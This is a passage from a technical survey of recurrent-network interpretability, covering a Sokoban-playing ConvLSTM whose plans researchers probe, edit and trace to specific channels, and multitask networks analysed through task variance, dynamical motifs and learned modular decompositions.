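Larger networks face the same constraint. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) counts d(τ + 1) combinations of feature and age for a network that must hold d features for τ steps. Sharma and colleagues trained networks of 100 units on 75 features with a delay of two steps, which makes 225 combinations. The best networks again placed the strongest directions for waiting inputs in the interference-free space.

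Temporal superposition makes it harder to isolate a memory by ablation. In the hand-built network, silencing unit 1 for one step erases the inputs aged 1 and 3, and silencing unit 2 erases those aged 0 and 2. No choice of window separates the two inputs in each pair. Linear probes have a similar problem. A probe trained to detect an input when it arrives reads h₂, but one step later the input is in h₁. An edit that adds a memory would also have to match the memory's age.

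We don't yet know how common this is in controllers. The theory assumes that inputs are rare and independent over time, but successive camera images are usually very similar. The fixed delay also matters, because Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained with random delays held their memories at fixed points instead of rotating them. If the lamp robot trained in corridors of many lengths, its memory would therefore probably stay in one direction, where we could probe or edit it at any time.

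## A Sokoban player that plans in its hidden state

The delay networks moved each memory to a new direction as it aged, which made the memories hard to isolate. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban instead keeps its intended moves in fixed places. Researchers have read these moves, edited them, and worked out part of the algorithm that produces them. The network has 1.29 million parameters, about 3,000 times as many as the network ARC's researchers could not explain.

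In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. One bad push can make a level impossible to solve, and the effect may not show until many moves later. The levels discussed here are 10 by 10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The training set has 900,000 levels and the test levels are new, so a policy cannot succeed by memorizing sequences of moves, as some Atari policies seem to.

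### A network with no planner built in

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced this design, the deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose hidden state keeps the shape of the board. The state is a stack of grids, or channels, each with one number per square. The network updates each square based on the 3-by-3 patch around it, using the same weights (a kernel) at every square.

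DRC(3,3) has three of these layers, with 32 channels each, and updates all of them three times for every move. Each update is a tick:

s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t))

Here i(t) is the encoded image of the board, s(t) is the state of all three layers, and f is one tick. The network runs three ticks per observation, so it has nine layers of computation before it chooses a move. The last layer feeds back into the first at the next tick. Every square also receives a summary of each channel over the whole board, so some information can cross the board quickly. After the third tick, a fully connected network turns the last layer into probabilities for the four moves.

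No part of this design simulates moves or compares them. Training rewarded the network for finishing levels and putting boxes on targets, and slightly penalized each step. After a billion steps of training, Guez and colleagues found that it solved 99% of test levels not filtered for difficulty. A network designed to simulate future moves solved 84%, and an LSTM without the grid layout solved 74%.

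### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time. To test the effect of extra time, they blocked the network's moves at the start of a level, so it received the first observation again for up to ten steps. Its solve rate on a harder, "medium" set of levels rose by about 5%. The LSTM without the grid layout did not improve.

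Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same design for two billion steps and found a similar effect. Six of these thinking steps raised the solve rate on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%. Much of the gain came from avoiding greedy moves. The network solved some levels only with the extra time. Without it, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on those levels, which could block the others.

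The network sometimes walks in a loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these loops seem to give it extra time to think, since walking in a circle leaves the puzzle unchanged while the hidden state keeps developing. Most loops begin in the first five steps of a level, and giving the network six thinking steps removed about three-quarters of these early ones. When the researchers replaced each loop with the same number of thinking steps, the network then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained versions with a "do nothing" move that carried a smaller penalty than walking, and these versions waited in place of many of the loops. An analyst who studied only recorded levels could easily mistake this use of the closed loop between network and puzzle for a flaw.

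### Reading and editing the plan

Better results with extra time don't show what the network computes during that time. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan in the hidden state. They trained their own DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, on a symbolic version of the board without its outer walls, and proposed two facts that the network might record about each square:

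- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level, and from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction.

Each fact has five possible values: the four directions and "never". The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so a probe that reads it from the hidden state is predicting the agent's behaviour.

For each layer, the researchers trained a linear probe that receives only the 32 activations at one square. The probe has 160 weights, too few to solve a Sokoban level by itself. Some future moves are obvious from the board, though, so they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation as a baseline. They scored both by macro F1, which weights the five values equally, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares. The hidden-state probes did far better than the baseline.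 Expanding the probes' input to a 3-by-3 patch helped the baseline considerably but barely helped the hidden-state probes, so the network stores the plan for a square mostly at that square.

Applying the probe to every square gives a map of arrows, which usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In one hand-built level, the first route took a box down a corridor to a nearby target, a move that would have blocked the corridor. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced this one. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, the maps predicted its later moves steadily better over the 15 extra ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved faster during the walking loops, by 0.96 percentage points of F1 per step, compared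 with 0.60 at matching moments outside them.

Bush and colleagues edited the plan to test whether it affects behaviour. Adding the probe's weight vector for a value, such as "push right", to the activations at a square should make the network represent that value there. They built 25 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing one box. They then rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each kind. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along that route and a single direction vector at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. They compared this with adding random vectors of similar size.

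| Edited layer | Walking: probe vectors | Walking: random vectors | Pushing: probe vectors | Pushing: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked fairly well in some cases, probably because any large disturbance along the short route can stop the agent from taking it, but their results varied widely between draws. The probe vectors worked much better, especially in the third layer, and the maps after an edit showed a new plan along the long route. The edit therefore seems to change the plan as well as the next move.

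These levels offered a clean choice between two routes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on ordinary hard levels. Their probe for box directions predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's direction produced the intended push in 49.3% of cases, and at least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5%. Many of the failures would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when any alternative direction counted. The success rate was above 90% in the walking levels, where the agent had a long walk with no box to push. On an ordinary level, the agent's moves mostly follow from where the boxes have to go.

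### From probes to channels

A probe can locate a plan without showing how the weights construct it. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went through all 96 channels of the 2024 network by hand. Some channels store their arrows a square or two away from the matching place on the board. Once the researchers corrected for this, many of the 96 channels could be read individually.

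| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in a particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in a particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of the directions above |
| Grid next action | 4 | The agent's next move, marked at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The same move, copied to every square |
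| Entity | 8 | A target, or sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some are short-term and cover roughly the next ten steps, while others are long-term and cover steps 10 to 50. When two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the short-term channels hold the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. Once the first push is over, its short-term channel stops suppressing the other directions, and the second push moves into the short-term channels.

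### One push plan, step by step

Taufeeque and colleagues trace an example in which a box has two equally good routes to a target. In a simplified version, an open 3-by-3 patch of floor has rows A to C and columns 1 to 3, with the box at A1 and the target at C3. The agent can push the box down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

The network starts paths at both ends. The encoder contains filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent, and these activate the first arrows. Extension kernels then lengthen each path by one square at a time. A forward kernel copies an arrow to the square it points to. A backward kernel copies it to the square behind, from which the same push would lead to it. In the example, one extension from each end is enough:

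| Stage | Down-first route | Right-first route |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box | Down at A1 | Right at A1 |
| Start at the target | Right at C2 | Down at B3 |
| Extend forwards | Down at B1 | Right at A2 |
| Extend backwards | Right at C1 | Down at A3 |

Both routes are now complete. A separate set of kernels joins the straight parts by letting a "down" arrow at B1 support a "right" arrow at C1. These turning kernels are much weaker than the straight ones, so the network favours routes with few corners.

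Negative values stop a path at a target or a wall. They can also remove a path that has already formed, because the extension kernels spread negative values as well as positive ones. If C1 were a wall, the negative value there would spread back to B1 and then A1, and the down-first route would fade.

With no wall, the two routes compete at A1, where the box can move in only one direction. Each short-term channel strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions at the same square. Two numbers show how this settles a tie. Let d and r be the strengths of "down" and "right", kept between 0 and 1, with

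d(t+1) = 2d(t) − r(t)

r(t+1) = 1.8r(t) − d(t)

| Tick | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

These weights are made up, but in the trained network "down" also strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does, and "down" wins. The competition works like the lamp memory, with one attractor for each choice. If both self-weights were 2, the tie at 0.5 would be an unstable fixed point. A head start can outweigh the bias, so "right" wins if it starts at 0.6 and "down" starts at 0.5.

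Once "right" has lost at A1, the rest of its route loses support. In the researchers' example, parts of both routes are visible by the second tick of the first step, one direction wins at the box's square at the end of the second step, and the remaining path is stable during the third.

The network still has to turn a box's path into moves for the agent. A kernel copies "down" at A1 to the agent-movement channel one square higher, where the agent has to stand to make that push. The agent-movement channels have their own extension kernels, which connect this square to the agent's current position. The grid next-action channels pick out the arrow under the agent, the pooled channels copy it across the board, and the final layers select the move. After the push, the encoder detects the box and agent in their new positions and cancels the arrows they have used.

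### Testing the account

If the path channels hold the plan, erasing their memory should do more damage than erasing that of other channels. At each step, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the stored activations of a group of channels with those that the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state. The channels could still respond to the board but had lost all older information. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of a random 37 path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels altered doesn't fully explain the difference. The results suggest that the path channels hold much of the memory that the network needs for these levels. The 10.5% drop means that some useful memory lies outside them, and because the researchers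 measured only one function, the experiment doesn't show a double dissociation.

The researchers also tried to steer the network at 10,000 moments in play by editing channels according to each channel's label. An edit counted as a success if it could make the agent take a chosen action instead of the one it would otherwise have taken.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
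| Grid next-action channels | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box directions, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent directions, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores are the least informative about planning, because the pooled channels sit just before the output and editing them is close to choosing the move directly. The box-movement score is more informative, since those channels affect the agent only through the later stages of the algorithm. It is barely higher than the box probe's score, and the margins of error overlap. The improvement over the probe is much clearer for agent directions. The researchers think the probes gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't affect the moves. The agent-movement channels still scored only 53.2%, partly because the test included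 moments when the agent was pushing a box, during which these channels have no effect.

More specific experiments altered single steps of the algorithm. When the researchers set the kernels connecting "down" and "right" to zero in a level with two equal routes, neither route suppressed the other, so both stayed active. To test pruning, they used a level where the path first runs into a dead end. Normally, a negative value at the wall erases the failed branch, and the path takes another route. When they made that value positive, the planned path went through the wall.

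They repeated the pruning test in 512 levels, at moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength next to a negative value. Making that value positive kept the arrow in place in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but only 48.9% for short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the negative values that short-term channels also receive from the competition between directions and from rules that avoid dead ends. This is plausible, but they did not check it by filtering out those cases.

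The same mechanisms appeared in four more networks trained from different random weights. The researchers labelled channels in these networks with an automatic rule, based on how well each channel predicts future moves, instead of by hand. By this rule, each network had between 28 and 36 box- and agent-movement channels, compared with 38 in the original. All had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had the full pattern of competition. The counts are rough because the rule reproduced the manual box and agent labels with an F1 of only 73.7%, and the ablation and steering scores come only from the original network. Even so, this is better evidence of a repeatable solution than most of the earlier cases, many of which depend on a single trained network.

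### Larger boards

The most useful test of the account was to run the network on larger boards. A ConvLSTM can run on a board of any size, but the fully connected network that selects the moves accepts only 10-by-10 boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the fully connected network with small probes that read the next move from the ConvLSTM's last layer. Without retraining, the modified network solved 64 of 484 levels larger than 10 squares in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards up to 15 by 15, but failed at 16 by 16 and above, however many thinking steps it had.

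More time did not help because the arrows in the path channels weaken with distance, and on a 40-by-40 board they disappear after 10 to 15 squares. If each extension multiplied an arrow's strength by 0.8, 11% of the original strength would remain after 10 squares and 0.4% after 25. Running the network for longer wouldn't raise these figures, because every new arrow depends on the weak one beside it. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 would change the factor to 0.96, leaving 66% after 10 squares and 36% after 25.

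Taufeeque and colleagues tried this by multiplying the kernels that act on the trained network's hidden state by 1.2. The network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. It also solved a 40-by-40 version of the dead-end level, which it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40-by-40 level as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows the network stuck in a loop on that level at 1.4. In the calculation above, 1.4 would turn 0.8 into 1.12, so arrows would get stronger with distance. A real channel's activation has an upper limit, but wrong paths would still be hard to erase, which is consistent with the network getting stuck.

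This comes close to passing the third test of understanding. The researchers diagnosed a failure from the internal mechanism and fixed it by scaling weights by a single number, without further training. But the evidence comes from two kinds of hand-built level. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels also worked less well than scaling all the hidden-state kernels, which suggests that the path channels don't contain everything that matters for long routes.

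### What the description leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They are confident that these channels affect the agent only through the short-term path channels, but say that the unlabeled channels are sometimes important and seem to matter more on difficult levels. The labels also leave much of the activity unexplained. A linear formula based on the contents of the board and the future moves predicted the activations of box-movement channels with an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.21 for the board alone. They treat 0.66 as a lower bound, because the formula cannot represent a path that is still forming or one that the network has rejected.

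They also simplified the network by focusing on the hidden state h, one of an LSTM's two kinds of stored state, because the other, the cell state c, seemed to matter little. But replacing c with its average at the start of each step reduced the network's performance by 21%. Nobody has used the description to estimate the solve rate mechanistically.

A larger gap in the account is how the network fits together the paths of different boxes, which it represents separately. The account explains much better how a single path forms, but finding a route for one box is fairly easy. Sokoban is hard because boxes block one another, so the order in which they are pushed matters. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first, and the researchers cannot say how it decides when to switch. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square can also change the chosen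 plan for no apparent reason.

The convolutional architecture made this analysis much easier. Each channel has the shape of the board, so an activation at one square naturally relates to that square or its neighbours, and a kernel that extends a path in one place does so everywhere. A channel came to mean "push the box down" through training, but the designers had already divided the state into squares. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence, but that network is also convolutional. Most recurrent networks have no such spatial layout, so an analyst would first have to find the parts, perhaps by splitting up the weights instead of the activations.

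### Whether "planning" is the right word

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The evidence that this agent forms plans and acts on them is strong. Probes read its intended moves up to 50 steps ahead, and editing those moves changes what it does. Evaluation is harder to establish. They inferred it from examples in which the agent replaced a bad route with a better one, which could also happen if the network corrected its plan by rules of thumb. The later work on the weights makes their interpretation more convincing, because it identifies a signal that starts at an obstacle and removes the path leading to it.

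"Search" is a stricter term, which Taufeeque and colleagues defined in 2024 as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not do this, because they had found no representation of each plan's value and the thinking time a level needed did not track the work done by A*, a standard search algorithm. A year later, they described the same network as doing a form of bidirectional search. They had found competing paths, kernels that predict where a push leads, and activations whose strength determines which path the network keeps. They compared these activations to a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates future reward.

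One of the paper's own experiments counts against that comparison. The researchers started the network with two partial paths for a box, one 13 squares long in total and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, even though every step reduces the reward. When the longer path started three squares short instead, the network chose the shorter one. So the outcome depends on which path connects first and how strongly, and the activations don't measure length. The network usually takes short routes because paths grow at a limited speed, and a short one tends to connect sooner.

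That is a poor match for a value function, but it doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search also finds shortest paths by spreading outwards and stopping at the first connection, without giving any path a value. For a single box, the network's method looks much like this, with growth from both ends and pruning added. So it is fair to say that the network plans, and that it searches for the routes of individual boxes. It is still unknown whether it also searches over the order in which to move the boxes.

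Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, an AI system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. Researchers worry about such systems because the learned goal could differ from the one that training rewarded. Here the only difference is that the path channels ignore the cost of each step, which is harmless. Taufeeque and colleagues could recognise this difference because they knew the exact reward and could see each path on the board.

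## Networks trained on many tasks and the parts they reuse

The Sokoban player's board-shaped layout helps an analyst find its parts. In a recurrent network without such a layout, an analyst can instead compare activity across tasks, if the network has learned several. For example, two tasks that both need a memory might share one or use separate ones.

In 2019, a group of neuroscientists trained networks of 256 units, each on 20 short tasks, most borrowed from animal experiments. The networks received three kinds of input. The network had to wait while a fixation signal was on and respond when it turned off. Two rings of input units, called modalities, represented directions, like positions on a clock face. Each task had its own rule unit, which was on when the network had to perform that task. The network responded by indicating a direction on an output ring.

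The correct response is the stimulus direction in the Go task and the opposite direction in the Anti task. In DM1 (for "decision-making"), two directions appear in the first modality, and the network has to pick the stronger one. Other tasks add a delay or require the network to ignore one modality or judge whether two stimuli match. Training mixed the tasks at random and adjusted every weight. The responses did not affect later inputs, so these networks, like ARC's, are not controllers.

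### Units that vary in the same tasks

The 2019 study measured each unit's part in a task by its task variance, the variance of its activity across all the stimuli in that task, without noise. Suppose a unit's activity is 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 for four stimuli in DM1, but 0.5 for every stimulus in Anti. Its task variance is 0.09 in DM1 and 0 in Anti. To compare two tasks A and B, the researchers used the fractional task variance:

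FTV = (V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

This is +1 for a unit that varies only in task A, −1 for one that varies only in task B, and 0 for one that varies equally in both.

Grouping units with similar task variances produced about 15 clusters in the main example. Many of these clusters served a process that several tasks share. Silencing one cluster mainly harmed performance on the Anti tasks. Silencing another harmed decisions about the first modality, and silencing a third harmed decisions about the second.

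Two of the tasks show stimuli in both modalities and require the network to ignore one of them. One group of units was active when the first modality mattered, another when the second did, and a third in both cases. Silencing the first group destroyed performance when the first modality mattered and left the other decision tasks intact. Silencing the second group did the reverse, and silencing the third harmed all the decision tasks. The weights suggest an explanation, since the first two groups inhibit each other and both excite the third, and the rule input for each task inhibits the group that handles the irrelevant modality.

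The lesions are necessary because task variance can miss important units. A unit that holds one value throughout a task, perhaps to suppress an irrelevant group, has a task variance of 0 even if the task fails without it. Later work also combines task variance with lesions. For example, *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* compares fractional task variances in 20 networks trained on several decision tasks, and reports the effect of silencing whole clusters in one of those networks.

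### A memory that two tasks share

Clusters show which units take part in a task but not what they compute. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for the computation in the fixed points of networks trained on 15 similar tasks. Most of their networks used the softplus activation function, ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive.

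These tasks suit Sussillo and Barak's method because, apart from noise, the inputs change only between periods of a task, such as when the stimulus appears or disappears. Each period therefore has its own set of fixed points. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of test cases for models of neural activity, includes the 15 tasks partly for this reason.

Driscoll and colleagues define a dynamical motif as the dynamics around a set of fixed points that carry out a particular computation. Some motifs are used for memory: two attractors can store one of two categories, a ring of attractors can store a direction, and a plane of attractors can store both a direction and its strength. Others are used for decisions and have unstable fixed points that push the network's state away from a boundary. A third kind rotates a stored pattern into the state-space directions that the output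 weights read.

In the task MemoryPro, the network sees a direction, waits after it disappears, and then points to it. Suppose the stimulus is at 40 degrees. A network trained only on this task goes through four periods:

- Before the stimulus, the state settles at a fixed point in the middle of a ring of other fixed points.
- While the stimulus is on, the state moves away from the middle, towards a fixed point for 40 degrees. It moves in directions that the output weights ignore, so the network does not respond early.
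- When the stimulus disappears, the inputs are the same as before it, so the same fixed points return. But the state now starts away from the middle and settles on the ring, where its position stores the direction.
- When the fixation signal disappears, the ring turns into directions that the output weights read, and the network points to 40 degrees.

MemoryAnti is the same except that the correct response is the opposite direction, 220 degrees. In a network trained on both tasks, the rule input moves an unstable fixed point during the stimulus period, which sends the state towards a different stable point in each task. The state then settles on the ring at a position set by the response direction. After that, both tasks use the same ring to store the direction and to respond. A stimulus at 40 degrees in MemoryAnti therefore leads to the same stored direction as one at 220 degrees in MemoryPro.

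To check that the ring really is shared, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the input from that of one task to that of the other:

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each step. If a fixed point moved smoothly over the whole range, they counted it as the same motif in both tasks.

This test distinguishes the lamp memory's two attractors. As the memory's input goes from 0 to 1, the positive attractor moves smoothly from 0.9575 to about 0.995, so it counts as shared. The negative attractor vanishes at the bifurcation, and a state that was following it jumps to about +0.99.

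Driscoll and colleagues saw a similar jump between DelayAnti, which requires a response away from the stimulus after a delay, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response towards the stimulus. During the stimulus, the states in these two tasks also moved in mostly separate subspaces. The jump doesn't prove that the tasks share nothing, because another route between the two inputs might avoid it. The test can also include inputs the network never received in training. A smooth path therefore shows that two sets of fixed points are related, but not that the network ever moves between them.

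Sharing also appeared in networks that were nearly ten times as large and had no noise, so it isn't limited to networks that are short of units. Driscoll and colleagues think the cause is the overlap between the tasks, perhaps together with the way networks learn by gradient descent.

### Lesions and new instructions

In a 128-unit network trained on all 15 tasks, the researchers grouped units by their variance in each period of each task, then silenced six clusters or pairs of clusters. One of these lesions harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro, it barely changed the fixed points or the path of the state during the stimulus, but during the response the ring of fixed points no longer rotated far enough into the directions that drive the output. Silencing a cluster that varied in Anti tasks left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

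This links a lesion's effect on behaviour to a particular change in the dynamics, which the 2019 study had not done. The link between clusters and motifs is imprecise, though. The number of clusters depends on a cutoff, and the researchers had to silence two neighbouring clusters together to test each of the two kinds of memory. All six examples come from one network.

The best evidence that the motifs are reusable parts comes from teaching trained networks a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on other tasks, froze all the existing weights, and then taught them MemoryAnti by training only the weights from a new rule unit for that task. In a network of 256 units, this means training 256 weights while all 65,536 recurrent weights stay fixed. Performance on the old tasks cannot change, because the new rule unit is off during them.

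Networks already trained on the other 14 tasks quickly learned MemoryAnti through the rule input alone. So did networks trained only on DelayAnti, which supplies the opposite response, and MemoryPro, which supplies the ring. Networks trained on DelayPro and MemoryPro were slower and less consistent because they had no motif for opposite responses. They reused the ring but had to learn new stimulus dynamics through the rule input. Networks with no earlier training did much worse, so a random recurrent network with a well-chosen input is not enough. Two stimulus-matching tasks share few motifs with the others, and networks learned them less well through the rule input alone than when all the weights were trained.

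The 2019 networks could sometimes perform a task from a combination of instructions without further training. Switching on the rule units for Anti and delayed Go, and setting the unit for Go to −1, made the networks perform delayed Anti well. Subtracting Go from delayed Go leaves the instruction to wait, which is added to Anti's instruction to respond in the opposite direction. This arithmetic correctly predicted how the networks would respond to an input they had never received, but it failed for the matching tasks.

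### Why tanh networks look different

The lesions depend on finding groups of units to silence, and not every network has such groups. The 2019 study trained 256 networks with different designs and found that the activation function had the largest effect on clustering. More than 80% of the networks with softplus or ReLU had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, had only two clusters. This was the fewest the algorithm could report. In tanh networks, most units varied about equally in both tasks of a pair.

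The researchers suggested studying the state of the whole network instead of looking for clusters, but they did not claim that such networks have no structure. Driscoll and colleagues went further and argued that tanh networks contain similar clusters that don't line up with single units. Their evidence is that task periods with similar variance patterns in softplus networks also tended to have similar patterns in tanh networks.

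Their proposed explanation is that two motifs interfere less if they use perpendicular directions, and units that cannot be negative make it hard to find such directions without giving each motif its own units. The patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and both use two units, but the second contains a negative value. If neither pattern has negative values, every term in their dot product is zero or more, so the dot product can be zero only if no unit is active in both. Tanh allows negative values, so motifs can be perpendicular and still share every unit.

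This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the rectified tanh in the 2019 survey is never negative either. Unlike softplus and ReLU, it levels off at 1, which may also discourage clusters. Differences in architecture complicate the comparison, since the plain recurrent networks with tanh or rectified tanh failed to learn all 20 tasks, and the survey's successful ones were gated.

### Looking for modules in rotated coordinates

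Similar variance patterns don't show that a part of a tanh network serves one task and not another. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested this by ablation. They multiply the hidden state by a matrix Q and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_res)

The first two blocks should serve tasks A and B, and the third holds everything else. Q can be a permutation, an orthogonal matrix or an invertible matrix, and each family contains the one before it. A permutation only reorders the units, so each block is a set of neurons. An orthogonal matrix rotates the state, so each block can be a set of perpendicular directions that mix neurons. An invertible matrix can also stretch and skew the state.

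A rotation may not be enough. For example, a network with two units could store a memory m and a speed v as h₁ = m + v and h₂ = v. Later layers would then read the memory as h₁ − h₂ and the speed as h₂.

| Ablation | New state | Memory reading | Speed reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unit 1 | (0, v) | −v | v |
| Delete unit 2 | (m + v, 0) | m + v | 0 |
| Set h₁ − h₂ to zero, keeping h₂ | (v, v) | 0 | v |
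| Set h₂ to zero, keeping h₁ − h₂ | (m, 0) | m | 0 |

Deleting unit 2 spoils both functions. The last two ablations separate the two functions perfectly, but the coordinates h₁ − h₂ and h₂ are not perpendicular, so no single rotation gives both coordinates.

Saha and colleagues limit how unevenly Q can stretch the state. Without this limit, an ablation could put the network in states far from any it normally reaches. For example, if two directions are 10 degrees apart, removing the component along one while keeping the component along the other can make a state almost six times as long.

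To learn Q, they attach a linear readout to each of the first two blocks and train both readouts and Q together, so that z_A is enough to produce the answers for task A and z_B is enough for task B. They then run the whole network on 500 new trials per task, setting z_A or z_B to zero at every step. The double dissociation index (DDI) summarises the result:

DDI = max(min(S_A, S_B) − max(C_A, C_B), 0)

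S_A and S_B are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two ablations should harm, and C_A and C_B are the drops on the tasks they should spare. Suppose removing z_A lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, while removing z_B lowers it by 50 on task B and 5 on task A. The index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A score of 0 means that the larger unwanted drop at least equaled the smaller intended drop, which can happen even when the ablations have an effect.

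The networks had 256 units and performed each of 11 tasks with over 95% accuracy. For Anti and DM1, which need different computations, the scores were:

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74% of units had a fractional task variance (FTV) above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30% in the tanh network. Searching for a better set of units in the tanh network raised its score only to 0.08, so ranking units by variance wasn't the main problem. The results support Driscoll and colleagues' view that tanh networks can have separable parts that share neurons.

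The scores also show that the search is imperfect. Every rotation is an invertible linear map, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. But the softplus network scored 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map. A low score may therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the network lacks such parts.

### How much the search can create

The analyst names two tasks and then searches a very large family of matrices for one that separates them. With 256 dimensions, such a search might find a separation in almost any network.

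Ablation on new trials answers part of this objection, because removing information that the network doesn't use would do little harm. The training objective requires only that each block be sufficient for its task, so the network may not need the block. Saha and colleagues give an example of this difference from ten tanh networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Linear regression found one direction that tracked the motion evidence (R² = 0.77) and another that tracked the colour evidence (R² = 0.76), but removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

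In these networks, only the invertible maps found useful blocks. The average accuracies were:

| Ablation | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining block | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Each of the first two ablations lowers accuracy on one judgement almost to the 50% expected from guessing and barely affects the other. The last row shows that both judgements also depend on something outside the two named blocks.

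Other tests show that the search doesn't always succeed. DM1 shares most of its computation with two variants, one that adds a delay and one that requires the network to ignore a modality. When Saha and colleagues tried to separate DM1 from each variant, the best score was 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps scored 0.261 on average, while random maps that stretched the state by the same amounts scored 0.0009 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010.

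These tests make it unlikely that flexibility alone produces the separation. But Saha and colleagues ran the random and shuffled tests on the motion and colour networks, not on the network that scored 0.47 for Anti and DM1. That score is the best result across several block sizes and limits on stretching. During training, they also regularly scored each map with a rough version of the ablation test and kept the best one. Testing on new trials protects against fitting noise in particular trials, but not against choosing maps by how well they dissociate the tasks. The tests that failed used the same selection, which suggests that selection did not create the whole effect.

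The index also covers only the two named tasks. A block that is essential for Anti but not for DM1 might also be essential for several of the other nine tasks, and would then be better described as a shared motif than as an Anti module. Lesioning the block and measuring performance on all 11 tasks, as the earlier studies did with their clusters, would show which description fits.

Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to pretrained vision and language models, separating content from style in images and syntax from meaning in sentences. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours shared its style 16 times as often in the style block as in the content block. When the blocks were sets of units, the ratio was 1.1. This evidence comes from retrieving similar images and sentences, not from ablation, so it doesn't show that the models use the blocks separately.

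### Modules from correlated activity

An analyst can also look for parts without naming any functions in advance. Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2024), in *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, calculated the correlation between every pair of units and divided the units into groups that maximise

Q = Σ (A_ij − P_ij), summed over pairs in the same group

Here Q is a score, not the matrix used above. A_ij is the correlation between units i and j, and P_ij is the value expected by chance. Units that rise and fall together tend to be in the same module.

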